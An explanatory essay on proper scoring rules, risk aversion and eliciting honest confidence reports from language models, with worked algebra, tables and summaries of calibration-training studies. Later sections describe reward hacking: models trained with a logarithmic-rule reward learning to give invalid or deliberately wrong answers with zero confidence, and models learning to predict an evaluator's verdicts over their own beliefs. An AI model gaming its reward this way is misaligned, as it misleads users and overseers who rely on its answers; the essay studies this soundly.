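# Proper Scoring Rules, Risk Neutrality and Honest Confidence from Language Models

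## Scoring rules, honest reports and risk neutrality

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a reported probability once the outcome is known. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Economists pay people according to such rules to find out what they believe, and AI researchers now use them to grade, and sometimes to train, language models that state how sure they are of an answer. The appeal of a *proper* scoring rule is that someone who wants the highest average score can do no better than report the probability they actually hold. This is guaranteed only if the average score is all they care about.

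*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows with a small example how it can fail. An investor asks an analyst for the probability r that a project will succeed, and pays 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The payment is therefore smaller the further the report is from the outcome. Suppose the analyst believes the project has a 0.75 chance of success. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which is 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way.

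The honest report pays 6.25 more on average than the certain 75, but it has a one-in-four chance of paying only 43.75. Some analysts would rather have the certain 75. Economists model these preferences with a utility function U, which turns each payment into a number for how much the analyst values it. The analyst then picks the report with the highest expected utility. If U is a straight line, only the average payment matters and the analyst is risk neutral. If U is concave, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The possible drop from 75 to 43.75 then matters more, relative to the possible gain, than its size in money suggests, and the analyst is risk averse. If U is convex, each extra unit adds more than the one before, and the analyst is risk seeking.

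The certainty equivalent puts this on a money scale. It is the sure payment that the analyst values exactly as much as the gamble. Liu and Saona work with the exponential utility −exp(−θ·payoff), where a larger θ means more risk aversion (constant absolute risk aversion, in the economists' term). For the honest report, the certainty equivalent is −(1/θ)·log(0.75·exp(−93.75θ) + 0.25·exp(−43.75θ)), and it falls as θ grows:

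| θ | Certainty equivalent of reporting 0.75 | Better of the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (risk neutral) | 81.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 78.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.023 | 75.0 | roughly a tie |
| 0.05 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| very large | close to 43.75 | 0.5 |

An analyst with θ = 0.01 prefers honesty to reporting 0.5, but would prefer some report in between to either. The values of θ also depend on the unit of money. If the payments ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, an analyst would be indifferent between honesty and reporting 0.5 at a θ of about 2.3.

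### What makes a rule proper

Let p be the reporter's belief that the event will happen and r the report. A scoring rule is proper if its expected score, calculated with p, is at its highest when r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard general treatment. For a yes-or-no event, the two rules that matter most are

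- the quadratic (Brier) rule: the score is −(r − x)²;
- the logarithmic rule: the score is log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not.

The investor's payment is the quadratic rule multiplied by 100 and moved up by 100, and neither change affects which report has the highest average. That the quadratic rule is strictly proper takes two lines:

Expected score = −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

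= −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The reporter cannot change the last term. The first term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so an honest report maximizes the expected score, and a misreport lowers it by exactly (r − p)². In the investor's example, the reduction is 100 × 0.25² = 6.25, the difference between 81.25 and 75.

Because the penalty is squared, a small lie lowers the expected score very little. An analyst who shades a report by 0.05 loses an expected quarter of a unit on a scale of 100, so even a mild dislike of risk can make shading worthwhile.

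The logarithmic rule's expected score is p·log r + (1 − p)·log(1 − r), which also peaks at r = p, but a reporter who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for questioning experts, says that under this rule, too, the expert reports the true probability if she cares only about the expected payoff and not its risk.

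Many plausible payment formulas are improper. If the payment is r when the event happens and 1 − r when it does not, an analyst with a belief of 0.75 expects 0.25 + 0.5r, so the best report is 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this linear score, which they call intuitively appealing and improper. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. A rule that pays 1 when the side the analyst rated likelier comes true, and 0 otherwise, gives the same analyst a 0.75 chance of payment for reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. An honest report is then one of the best, but the investor learns only which side the analyst favours. Liu and Saona prove that, among rules with fixed payments, essentially only coarse rules of this type and rules whose payment ignores the report stay proper at every degree of risk aversion.

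*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that any strictly convex function yields a strictly proper scoring rule. Given a strictly convex curve G over beliefs from 0 to 1, a report r commits the reporter to the line tangent to the curve at r. The line's height at 0 is the payment for failure, its height at 1 is the payment for success, and its height at p is the expected score of a reporter with belief p. The curve lies above its tangent lines except where they touch it, so a reporter with belief p gets the highest expected score by reporting p. Because this argument compares expected scores, it applies as it stands only to a risk-neutral reporter.

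### Honest and calibrated reports

A report is honest if it equals the reporter's own belief, and calibrated if it matches how often such events occur. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of each of a hundred claims, and 70 turn out to be true. Reporting 0.9 each time is honest but badly calibrated, while reporting 0.7 would be calibrated but would misstate what the forecaster thinks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a football example that involves plain assertions instead of probabilities. A referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes and overrules their accurate call, so his ruling is honest but false.

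Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give a converse example. A system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If the system has internal grounds for being surer of some answers than of others, most of its reports are also dishonest.

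Whether a proper rule rewards honesty or calibration depends on whether the average score is calculated from the forecaster's beliefs or from real outcomes. A forecaster who believes 0.9 expects to do best by reporting 0.9, because p in the algebra above stands for the belief. But the real frequency is 0.7, so under the quadratic rule reporting 0.9 loses an average of 0.25 per claim and reporting 0.7 loses 0.21, a difference of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. A reporter who reasons from beliefs therefore has an incentive to be honest, while a process that adjusts reports in response to real scores moves towards calibration.

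Research on language models uses the word "honesty" for both properties. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) assesses honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its actual ability, which is calibration. By contrast, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a training method meant to bring out uncertainty already present in the model, and warns that training towards accuracy can overwrite the model's original beliefs.

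### Stated confidence in language models

Stated confidence is a probability that a model writes out, usually the probability that its own answer is correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) traces the subject to two findings from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, and Lin and colleagues found that training can teach a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. The model still generates the stated probability as it does any other output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right.

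The measurements mostly show overconfidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to forecast news events. Only 70% of the forecasts it stated at 0.93 came true, and only 44% of those it stated at 0.75. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer will prove correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated numbers and 0.044 for the probe, but both were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, ran multiple-choice tests across several languages and likewise found that written numbers were the worst calibrated of the signals they compared, while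 probabilities taken directly from the model's output layer were the best.

A model's written confidence can differ from a probe's output without being a lie. Researchers train such probes on labels of right and wrong answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that this brings in outside information, which makes it hard to treat a probe's output as something the model believes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to treating it as the model's true belief. It reports that accuracy information and stated confidence lie along almost perpendicular directions inside the models it tested, and it attributes miscalibration to a failure to read out the accuracy information already there.

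They instead look at what models do. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, asked the same models in a separate conversation to choose an action, and checked whether the action revealed information about the patient that the stated probability did not. It did, so the stated probabilities imperfectly summarized whatever guided the choices, but the discrepancy was fairly small for the strongest models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for output-layer probabilities.

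So the written numbers are informative. It is still unsettled which internal quantity an "honest" number should match, and anyone who claims that a model misreports its belief has to say how they measured that belief.

### Two kinds of reporter

A language model can stand in the analyst's place in two quite different ways.

In the first, the score is a training reward. The model produces an answer and a confidence, a program computes the score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this by adding a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. The reporter here is a policy, the trained tendency to produce some outputs rather than others, and it need not represent the score.

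Risk attitude must then be a property of the training. Suppose the code passed each score through a concave function before using it. Training would push the policy toward the reports that maximize the average transformed score, which a risk-averse analyst would also choose. The policy would look risk averse without ever having weighed a gamble. An update that follows the plain average of the raw scores is risk neutral by construction. We can therefore assess a policy's risk attitude by checking for a nonlinear transformation anywhere between the score and the weight update.

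In the second case, the model is asked for r and told in the prompt that it will receive 100[1 − (r − x)²] points. If it takes this into account, it is an agent in roughly the economist's sense, and its risk attitude is the curvature of the utility function that best describes its choices. One could offer it a choice between 75 points for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of 93.75 points and a 25% chance of 43.75, then vary the numbers and see which θ fits its choices.

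A single report of 0.5 would prove little, since an arithmetic slip or a habit of hedging can produce the same number. A model might also have no stable attitude to points at all, which would put the whole exercise in doubt. Studies of people can assume that they want more money, but Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a language model, and hard to give it a credible incentive in a simulation.

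Results about one kind of reporter do not carry over to the other without further argument. Friedl and colleagues make a similar distinction. The designer of an auction or a payment rule takes the participant's utility function as given and chooses incentives to suit it, whereas training shapes the utility function itself, and the honest behaviour has to persist later, when it is no longer rewarded. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and argues that reward is best understood as shaping a model's computations, and that the trained model will not in general come to value it. On that view, a model trained with a proper score may still be indifferent to a score offered in a prompt.

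### The outcome has to be observable

Every formula above contains the outcome x, so someone has to find out what happened before computing the score. For a weather forecast, this takes a day. For a model's confidence in its own answer, x is usually the verdict of a grader or an answer key, so the rule elicits the probability that the answer will be marked correct. If a model assigns probability 0.6 to its answer being true and 0.9 to the grader accepting it, reporting 0.9 maximizes its expected score.

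Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training on feedback. Developers cannot base feedback directly on facts they do not observe, so a true answer and an answer the evaluator would judge true earn the same reward as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. If the evaluator would make mistakes on cases outside the training set, and the training method has no preference among equally capable models, training may produce a model that predicts the evaluator's judgments instead of reporting its own beliefs. Their theorem concerns single assertions, not probabilities, but a score from a scoring rule also depends on the evaluator's verdict rather than on the fact itself, and risk neutrality does not change that.

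## How a nonlinear utility changes the best report

In the investor's example, the best report for an analyst with a belief of 0.75 and θ = 0.01 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and we can find it by taking one derivative.

Write S₁ = −(1 − r)² for the quadratic score if the event happens, and S₀ = −r² for the score if it does not. A reporter with belief p and utility function U looks for the r that maximizes

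p·U(S₁) + (1 − p)·U(S₀).

Raising r a little raises S₁ at the rate 2(1 − r) and lowers S₀ at the rate 2r. Let U′ be the slope of the utility function, that is, the utility that one more unit of score adds. At the best report, the expected gain from moving r offsets the expected loss:

p·U′(S₁)·2(1 − r) = (1 − p)·U′(S₀)·2r.

Rearranging gives the first-order condition:

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] · [U′(S₁)/U′(S₀)].

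The left side is the reported odds, and the first factor on the right is the odds the reporter believes. Risk attitude affects the report only through the second factor. For a risk-neutral reporter, U has the same slope everywhere, so the second factor is 1 and the report is honest.

If a reporter thinks the event is likely and reports more than 1/2, the score is higher when the event happens, so S₁ > S₀. Under a concave U, the slope is smaller at the higher score, so the factor is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the believed odds. The reporter gives up some score in the likely case to lose less in the unlikely one, as someone does when buying insurance. Under a convex U, the factor is above 1 and the report moves towards the nearer of 0 and 1.

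### Exponential utility in numbers

With the exponential utility −exp(−θ·payoff), the ratio of slopes depends only on the gap between the two scores, and under the quadratic rule that gap is S₁ − S₀ = 2r − 1. Taking logarithms, and writing logit p for the log-odds log[p/(1 − p)], turns the condition into

logit r = logit p − θ(2r − 1).

The report r appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it numerically. For p = 0.9 and θ = 1, the solution is about r = 0.825. Logit p is 2.197, so the right side is 2.197 − 0.65, or about 1.55, which matches the left side.

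The logarithmic rule gives a neater answer. Its two scores are log r and log(1 − r), so the gap between them is logit r itself, and the condition becomes logit r = logit p − θ·logit r, or

logit r = logit p/(1 + θ).

At θ = 1 this halves the log-odds, so a belief of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes a report of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The figures below are calculated from the two formulas, not measured from anyone's behaviour.

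| θ | Best report under the quadratic rule, belief 0.9 | Best report under the logarithmic rule, belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.957 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.933 | 0.988 |
| 0 (risk neutral) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.862 | 0.812 |
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.655 | 0.591 |

The investor paid on a scale of 100, so θ = 0.01 on that scale corresponds to θ = 1 here. The analyst with a belief of 0.75 would therefore report about 0.68.

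The two rules differ most for near-certain beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, risk aversion can lower the log-odds by at most θ, because 2r − 1 never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic rule, the reduction grows with the log-odds. At θ = 1, a reporter who is 99% sure reports about 0.975 under the quadratic rule and 0.909 under the logarithmic one. Even under the quadratic rule, the reporter states a 1-in-100 chance of error as about 1 in 40, which could matter a great deal to someone relying on the number.

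Under the quadratic rule, a risk-seeking reporter's best report jumps as the belief crosses 1/2 once θ falls below −2. The first-order condition then has several solutions for beliefs near 1/2, and the one closest to 1/2 is a local minimum of expected utility. At θ = −3, a reporter with a belief of 0.51 reports 0.93 and one with a belief of 0.49 reports 0.07. At θ = −5, the reporter with a belief of 0.51 reports 0.993. Under the logarithmic rule with θ = −1, the exponential utility cancels the logarithm. The reporter in effect faces the linear score, so the best report is exactly 1 for any belief above 1/2.

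The formula for the best report under the logarithmic rule is also the formula for temperature scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a neural network. Developers divide the network's log-odds by a constant T, the temperature, which they fit on labelled examples. A T above 1 makes overconfident outputs less extreme. A risk-averse reporter under the logarithmic rule divides the log-odds of its own belief by T = 1 + θ.

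So risk aversion can hide overconfidence. Suppose a reporter with θ = 1 believes 0.9 about claims that come true 75% of the time. It reports 0.75. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but they understate its confidence. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) raises this possibility about earlier experiments with human subjects, in which proper rules had seemed to produce better-calibrated forecasts than an improper one. It suggests that the subjects may have overreacted to new information, while shading in their reports hid part of the overreaction.

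### Beyond the quadratic and logarithmic rules

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports that Winkler and Murphy analyzed the quadratic rule in 1970 with parabolic and exponential utility functions. They found that risk-averse reporters hedge towards equal probabilities and risk-seeking ones move towards 0 or 1. In 1971 they calculated that a reporter with a parabolic utility and a belief of 0.9 should report about 0.64, a reduction of 0.2593. Under exponential utility, a reduction of that size would require a θ of nearly 6.

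Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove the general result for any strictly concave utility function. They assume a strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event that is smooth, symmetric between the two outcomes and has an upper limit on its payments. For a belief between 1/2 and 1, the best report lies strictly between 1/2 and the belief. A reporter who is more risk averse than another at every level of payment has a best report closer to 1/2. The same results hold symmetrically for beliefs below 1/2.

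Let s(r) be the payment if the event happens and s(1 − r) the payment if it does not. An honest report is best under risk neutrality only if the slopes of s satisfy p·s′(p) = (1 − p)·s′(1 − p) at every belief p. Substituting this into the risk-averse reporter's condition cancels the slopes of s and leaves the equation derived above for the quadratic rule. That equation therefore holds for the whole family, with only S₁ and S₀ changing from rule to rule.

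No increasing utility function, concave or convex, can move the best report across 1/2. A report r above 1/2 and its mirror image 1 − r offer the same two payments, but with the outcomes swapped. A reporter whose belief is above 1/2 therefore always prefers r, which pays more if the event happens.

This limits how much of the data on language models risk attitude could explain. Sarfati and colleagues found a 70% success rate for forecasts stated at 0.93. Taken alone, that result would fit a risk-seeking reporter with accurate beliefs of 0.7 and θ at about −0.67 under the logarithmic rule. But forecasts stated at 0.75 had a success rate of only 44%, and no curvature turns a belief of 0.44 into a report of 0.75. Risk aversion fits even less well, since it would imply beliefs more extreme than the stated numbers. At least part of the overconfidence must have another cause.

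### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, the reported probability rᵢ of each outcome is proportional to pᵢ·U′(Sᵢ), where pᵢ is the believed probability and U′(Sᵢ) is the slope of the utility function at the score for that outcome. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that this moves the ratios between reported probabilities closer to 1. If the reporter believes one outcome is twice as likely as another, the reported ratio lies between 1 and 2.

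In the best report, a probability can move past the equal share 1/n. The paper gives the example of a reporter with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 who faces the logarithmic rule with θ = 1. The best report takes the square root of each belief and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.347, 0.142 and 0.511. The first probability rises from below one third to above it because the reporter moves so much weight off the favourite that both other outcomes gain.

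Someone who takes such reports at face value can make a bad decision. Suppose a firm is choosing between two projects. Each can be a big success, a modest success or a failure, and either kind of success earns the same profit. One forecaster gives each outcome of the first project a probability of one third and reports honestly, because equal probabilities can't be compressed any further. Another forecaster believes the probabilities for the second project are 0.67, 0.01 and 0.32, so its chance of failure is slightly lower. Under the logarithmic rule with θ = 1, however, this forecaster reports a 0.38 chance of failure. The firm would therefore prefer the first project, which has the higher true chance of failure. (This is a numerical variant of a proof by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller.) With two outcomes this cannot happen between forecasters with the same utility function, because the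 report always rises with the belief.

The best report also depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. A forecaster who considers three outcomes equally likely reports honestly when asked for the probability of each. If asked only whether the first will happen, the same forecaster believes the probability is 1/3 but reports 0.41 under the logarithmic rule with θ = 1. A forecaster with beliefs of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 honestly reports 1/2 when asked only about the first outcome, but misreports when asked about all three. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller conclude that neither coarse nor fine questions are better in general. A risk-averse language model could likewise give one probability for its answer when asked whether it is correct and another when asked to spread probability over all the answer options.

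The problem may be much smaller for quantities on a continuous scale. In *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012) analysed a popular scoring rule for eliciting a whole distribution of beliefs about such a quantity. They conclude that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, one can recover most of the distribution's important features without correcting for risk attitude.

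### How the size of the payments matters

Under exponential utility, multiplying every score by a constant b has the same effect as multiplying θ by b, because the two only ever appear as a product. For the logarithmic rule,

logit r = logit p/(1 + θb).

Utility functions tend to be nearly linear over small ranges, so a reporter with little at stake is close to risk neutral. Raising the payments, which an investor might do to get more careful answers, therefore makes the answers less honest. Bickel recounts a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson that fits this pattern. The choice of scoring rule made little difference to what subjects reported, but steeper payments lowered the probability they gave to the most likely statement.

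Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the effect of payment size depends on relative risk aversion, the aversion to gambles whose size is a fixed share of the payment. Larger payments lead to more shading if relative risk aversion rises with the payment, as it does under exponential utility, but have no effect on the report if it is constant. As an example of the constant case, suppose a reporter has no other wealth, has utility equal to the logarithm of the payment, and receives b[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 or 0 as before. With a belief of 0.9, the best report is about 0.78, whether b is one dollar or a thousand. A flat fee reduces this reporter's shading. If b is one dollar and the investor adds ten dollars, the best report rises to 0.893. Under exponential utility, a flat fee doesn't change the best report.

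Which rule looks better also depends on the unit of payment. In the table above, the logarithmic rule distorts more than the quadratic rule at every θ. Bickel finds the opposite for most beliefs because he first rescales the rules to give the same score for a correct report of complete certainty and the same score for a report of equal probabilities. With those scores set at 1 and 0 and with θ = 1, the best report for a belief of 0.9 is 0.71 under the logarithmic rule and 0.68 under the quadratic. The quadratic rule has to be stretched more to fit that range, so its two possible payments are further apart for reports below about 0.90. Bickel's comparison is probably fairer for someone with a fixed budget, but it does not help where the scores come in their raw form.

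Bickel argues that the distortion hardly matters in practice. To keep every misreport on a yes-or-no question below 0.03 under the logarithmic rule, b must stay under about 14% of the reporter's risk tolerance, which is 1/θ in money. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, that limit is $1,400, far more than an experiment would normally pay. With four possible outcomes, it falls to about $750.

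Some evidence supports him. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, had 21 people report probabilities under the quadratic rule, then inferred their beliefs from their choices between gambles. For the 18 whose choices were consistent enough to use, the inferred beliefs differed from the reports by 3.6 percentage points on average, with no systematic bias. The sample is small, and only two subjects chose exactly as a risk-neutral person would.

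Sonnemans and Offerman also mention a theoretical reason to expect little distortion when people make many reports. If people care only about their final wealth, good and bad luck average out, so they should act as if risk neutral. Whether this holds depends on how the payments are combined. Under exponential utility, if a reporter receives the sum of many independent scores, expected utility is a product with one factor per report, so the best report on each question is the same as if it were the only one. If the reporter receives the average instead, each score is divided by the number of reports. This has the same effect as dividing θ by that number, so the distortion fades as the number of reports grows.

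Bickel's reassurance is hard to apply to a language model whose prompt mentions points, because his argument compares a payment with a risk tolerance in dollars, and points have no dollar value.

### Why reports pile up at exactly one half

Human subjects report exactly 50% more often than the theory so far can explain. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) describes an experiment that paid between 3 and 15 euros. Under an ordinary quadratic rule, 39.8% of the reports were exactly 50%, but only 5% would have been if subjects had reported truthfully.

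A smooth concave utility function pulls reports towards 1/2, but anyone whose belief differs from 1/2 should still report something other than 1/2. For someone with belief p, moving the report from 1/2 to 1/2 + d changes the expected score by 2d(p − 1/2) − d² and creates a gap of 2d between the two possible scores. The disutility of a small gamble grows with the square of that gap. If p is even slightly above 1/2, the gain of 2d(p − 1/2) therefore exceeds both the d² loss and the disutility when d is small enough, so the best report is above 1/2. Reports clump only if there is a kink, a point where the incentives change abruptly.

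Tversky and Kahneman proposed cumulative prospect theory in 1992 to describe how people actually choose, and it includes probability weighting. A person multiplies the utility of the better of two payments by a weight W(p), rather than by its probability p, and the utility of the worse one by 1 − W(p). In most estimates of W, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and their estimate for gains, a probability of 0.9 counts as about 0.71 and one of 0.5 as about 0.42.

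Under the quadratic rule, a report above 1/2 pays more if the event happens, and a report below 1/2 pays more if it doesn't. Someone with a belief of exactly 0.5 therefore gives the higher payment a weight of only 0.42 whether they report above or below 1/2, so moving in either direction looks like a poor bet. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, calculate that with these estimates every belief from 0.354 to 0.646 leads to a report of exactly 0.5. The upper limit is the point at which W(p) reaches 1/2. The curvature of the utility function doesn't affect this limit, because the two payments are equal at a report of 1/2 and the utility function therefore has the same slope at both.

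Outside that range, the report varies with the belief again but is still distorted. If utility is linear, the best report above 1/2 is the decision weight W(p), so someone whose belief is 0.9 reports 0.71. As the title *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* indicates, adjusting the payments to a person's utility function still leaves the decision weights in the report.

Offerman and Palley attribute most of the clumping to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Every payment to their subjects was positive, but they argue that people compare what they receive with what they expected when they reported, so a small payment can still feel like a loss. A parameter λ measures how much more a shortfall weighs than an equal surplus.

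In the paper's worked example, λ is 2.4, the belief is 0.7, and the scores are shifted and stretched so that a report of 0.5 gives 0 for certain. Reporting 0.7 gives 0.64 if the event happens and −0.96 if it does not. The reporter values this at −0.17, the expectation at which possible elation balances possible disappointment weighted by λ. Reporting 0.6 gives 0.36 or −0.44, which the reporter values at −0.05, so the best report is 0.5. For beliefs above 1/2, and without any other distortion, the model divides the believed odds by λ but does not let the report fall below 1/2. A belief of 0.9 therefore leads to a report of 0.79, while all beliefs between 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), here from 0.29 to 0.71, lead to a report of 0.5.

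In this model, the scale of the payments has no effect because the reference point moves with them. Changing the scale can therefore help distinguish the explanations. If a tenfold increase in payments makes reports more cautious, the cause is something like exponential utility. If the reports don't change, this kind of loss aversion is a better fit. Constant relative risk aversion would also leave them unchanged, but it would not produce the clumping.

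Clumping is worse for the investor than ordinary shading. Under a smooth concave utility, each belief leads to a different report, so someone who knew the utility function could work out the belief from the report. But a report of exactly 0.5 from the person in Carvalho and colleagues' calculation shows only that the belief lies between 0.354 and 0.646, and knowing more about that person's risk attitude would not narrow the range.

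Carvalho and colleagues consider risk neutrality an acceptable assumption for computational agents because people can program them. That is reasonable for software that computes its report from a formula, but nobody writes down a language model's utility function. A cluster of reports at 0.5 would not establish a kink in that function either, because a habit of hedging can produce the same number.

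A better test is to move the kink. Carvalho and colleagues show that the flat stretch appears wherever the two possible payments are equal, which need not be at 1/2. They take a quadratic rule that pays between 0 and 2 and add a bonus of 1 if the event does not happen. The two payments are then equal at a report of 0.75, and all beliefs from 0.816 to 0.926 lead to that report. With a bonus of 2.1, the payments are never equal, so the flat stretch disappears and every report again corresponds to a single belief.

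## What happens when a scoring rule is the training reward

A model trained on a proper score can learn to report confidence as a risk-seeking or risk-averse person would if the training algorithm gives some scores more influence than their size warrants. The most basic training method does not give scores this disproportionate influence.

### Why plain training is risk neutral

In policy-gradient training, the model samples a response to a prompt, a program gives the response a reward R, and the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

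(R − b) · ∇ log π(response).

Here π(response) is the probability that the model gives to this response, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make it more likely. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. Training makes responses with rewards above b more likely and those with rewards below b less likely, in proportion to the difference.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) restates the standard result that this update points, on average, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average. Because R enters only as a multiplier, plain training is risk neutral, meaning that a varying reward has the same average effect as a fixed reward equal to its mean. If the reward were the investor's payment, a report that earned 93.75 three times in four and 43.75 otherwise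 would gain probability at the same average rate as one that always earned 81.25.

If a model trained this way on a proper score still misreports, either training stopped before reaching the best policy or something between the score and the update is not linear. Developers sometimes add a nonlinear step on purpose. The logarithmic rule can give a score of minus infinity, so in *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when they use that rule as a reward. They show that the floored rule is no longer proper. A forecaster who is 99.95% sure does better by reporting 1, because the score for the unlikely outcome is already at its minimum. The damage is slight, since it affects only beliefs within about 0.003 of certainty. Bereket and Leskovec instead kept their rewards finite by allowing only reports from 1% to 99%.

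### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Most reasoning models are trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect. Replacing this reward with a scoring rule for confidence is worse, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tried a reward of this kind, and accuracy fell to zero.

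The paper's own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the two rewards together. If q is the stated confidence and 1[correct] equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])².

The bonus for a correct answer gives the model a stake in the event, but it does not depend on the report q, so the best report is still the honest one. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward for reporting honestly is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the probability that it is correct.

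The logarithmic rule works less well with a bonus of 1. An honest report then has an expected score of p + p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, falls to about −0.31 at p = 0.27 and becomes positive again only above about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. The model would therefore score higher on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger bonus shrinks this range but never removes it, because the slope of the expected logarithmic score for an honest report tends to minus infinity as p approaches 0.

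*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that a large enough bonus exists whenever the rule is bounded. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for a wider class of rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. With a bonus of 1, the quadratic term can have a weight of at most 1, which is the weight RLCR uses.

In a toy experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model saw up to five draws from a random source with five options and had to predict the next one, though it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic rule, it almost always gave the invalid answer with zero confidence. With the quadratic rule, it was right 34.4% of the time and its confidence was well calibrated. Training with the logarithmic rule did not cause this failure on ordinary question answering. However, Tan and colleagues report that models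 trained on practical datasets can learn to answer selected questions wrongly when the reward allows it, so the problem can matter outside toy experiments.

The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from each training question, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bins of reports.

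| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR with the logarithmic rule | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and removed most of the miscalibration. Training on maths problems gave a similar result, with calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy almost unchanged. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. A proper reward makes calibrated reports optimal on the training questions, but how well this carries over to other questions has to be measured.

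### Averaging over users' risk thresholds

Two other groups derived proper rewards from what users do with a confidence report. Kalai and colleagues considered a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being correct is at least t. They proposed giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

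Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried putting the threshold in the prompt. They drew a random threshold t for each training question, told the model the scoring scheme and rewarded it accordingly. But t hardly affected how often the model declined to answer. It declined too often when mistakes carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at the strictest threshold.

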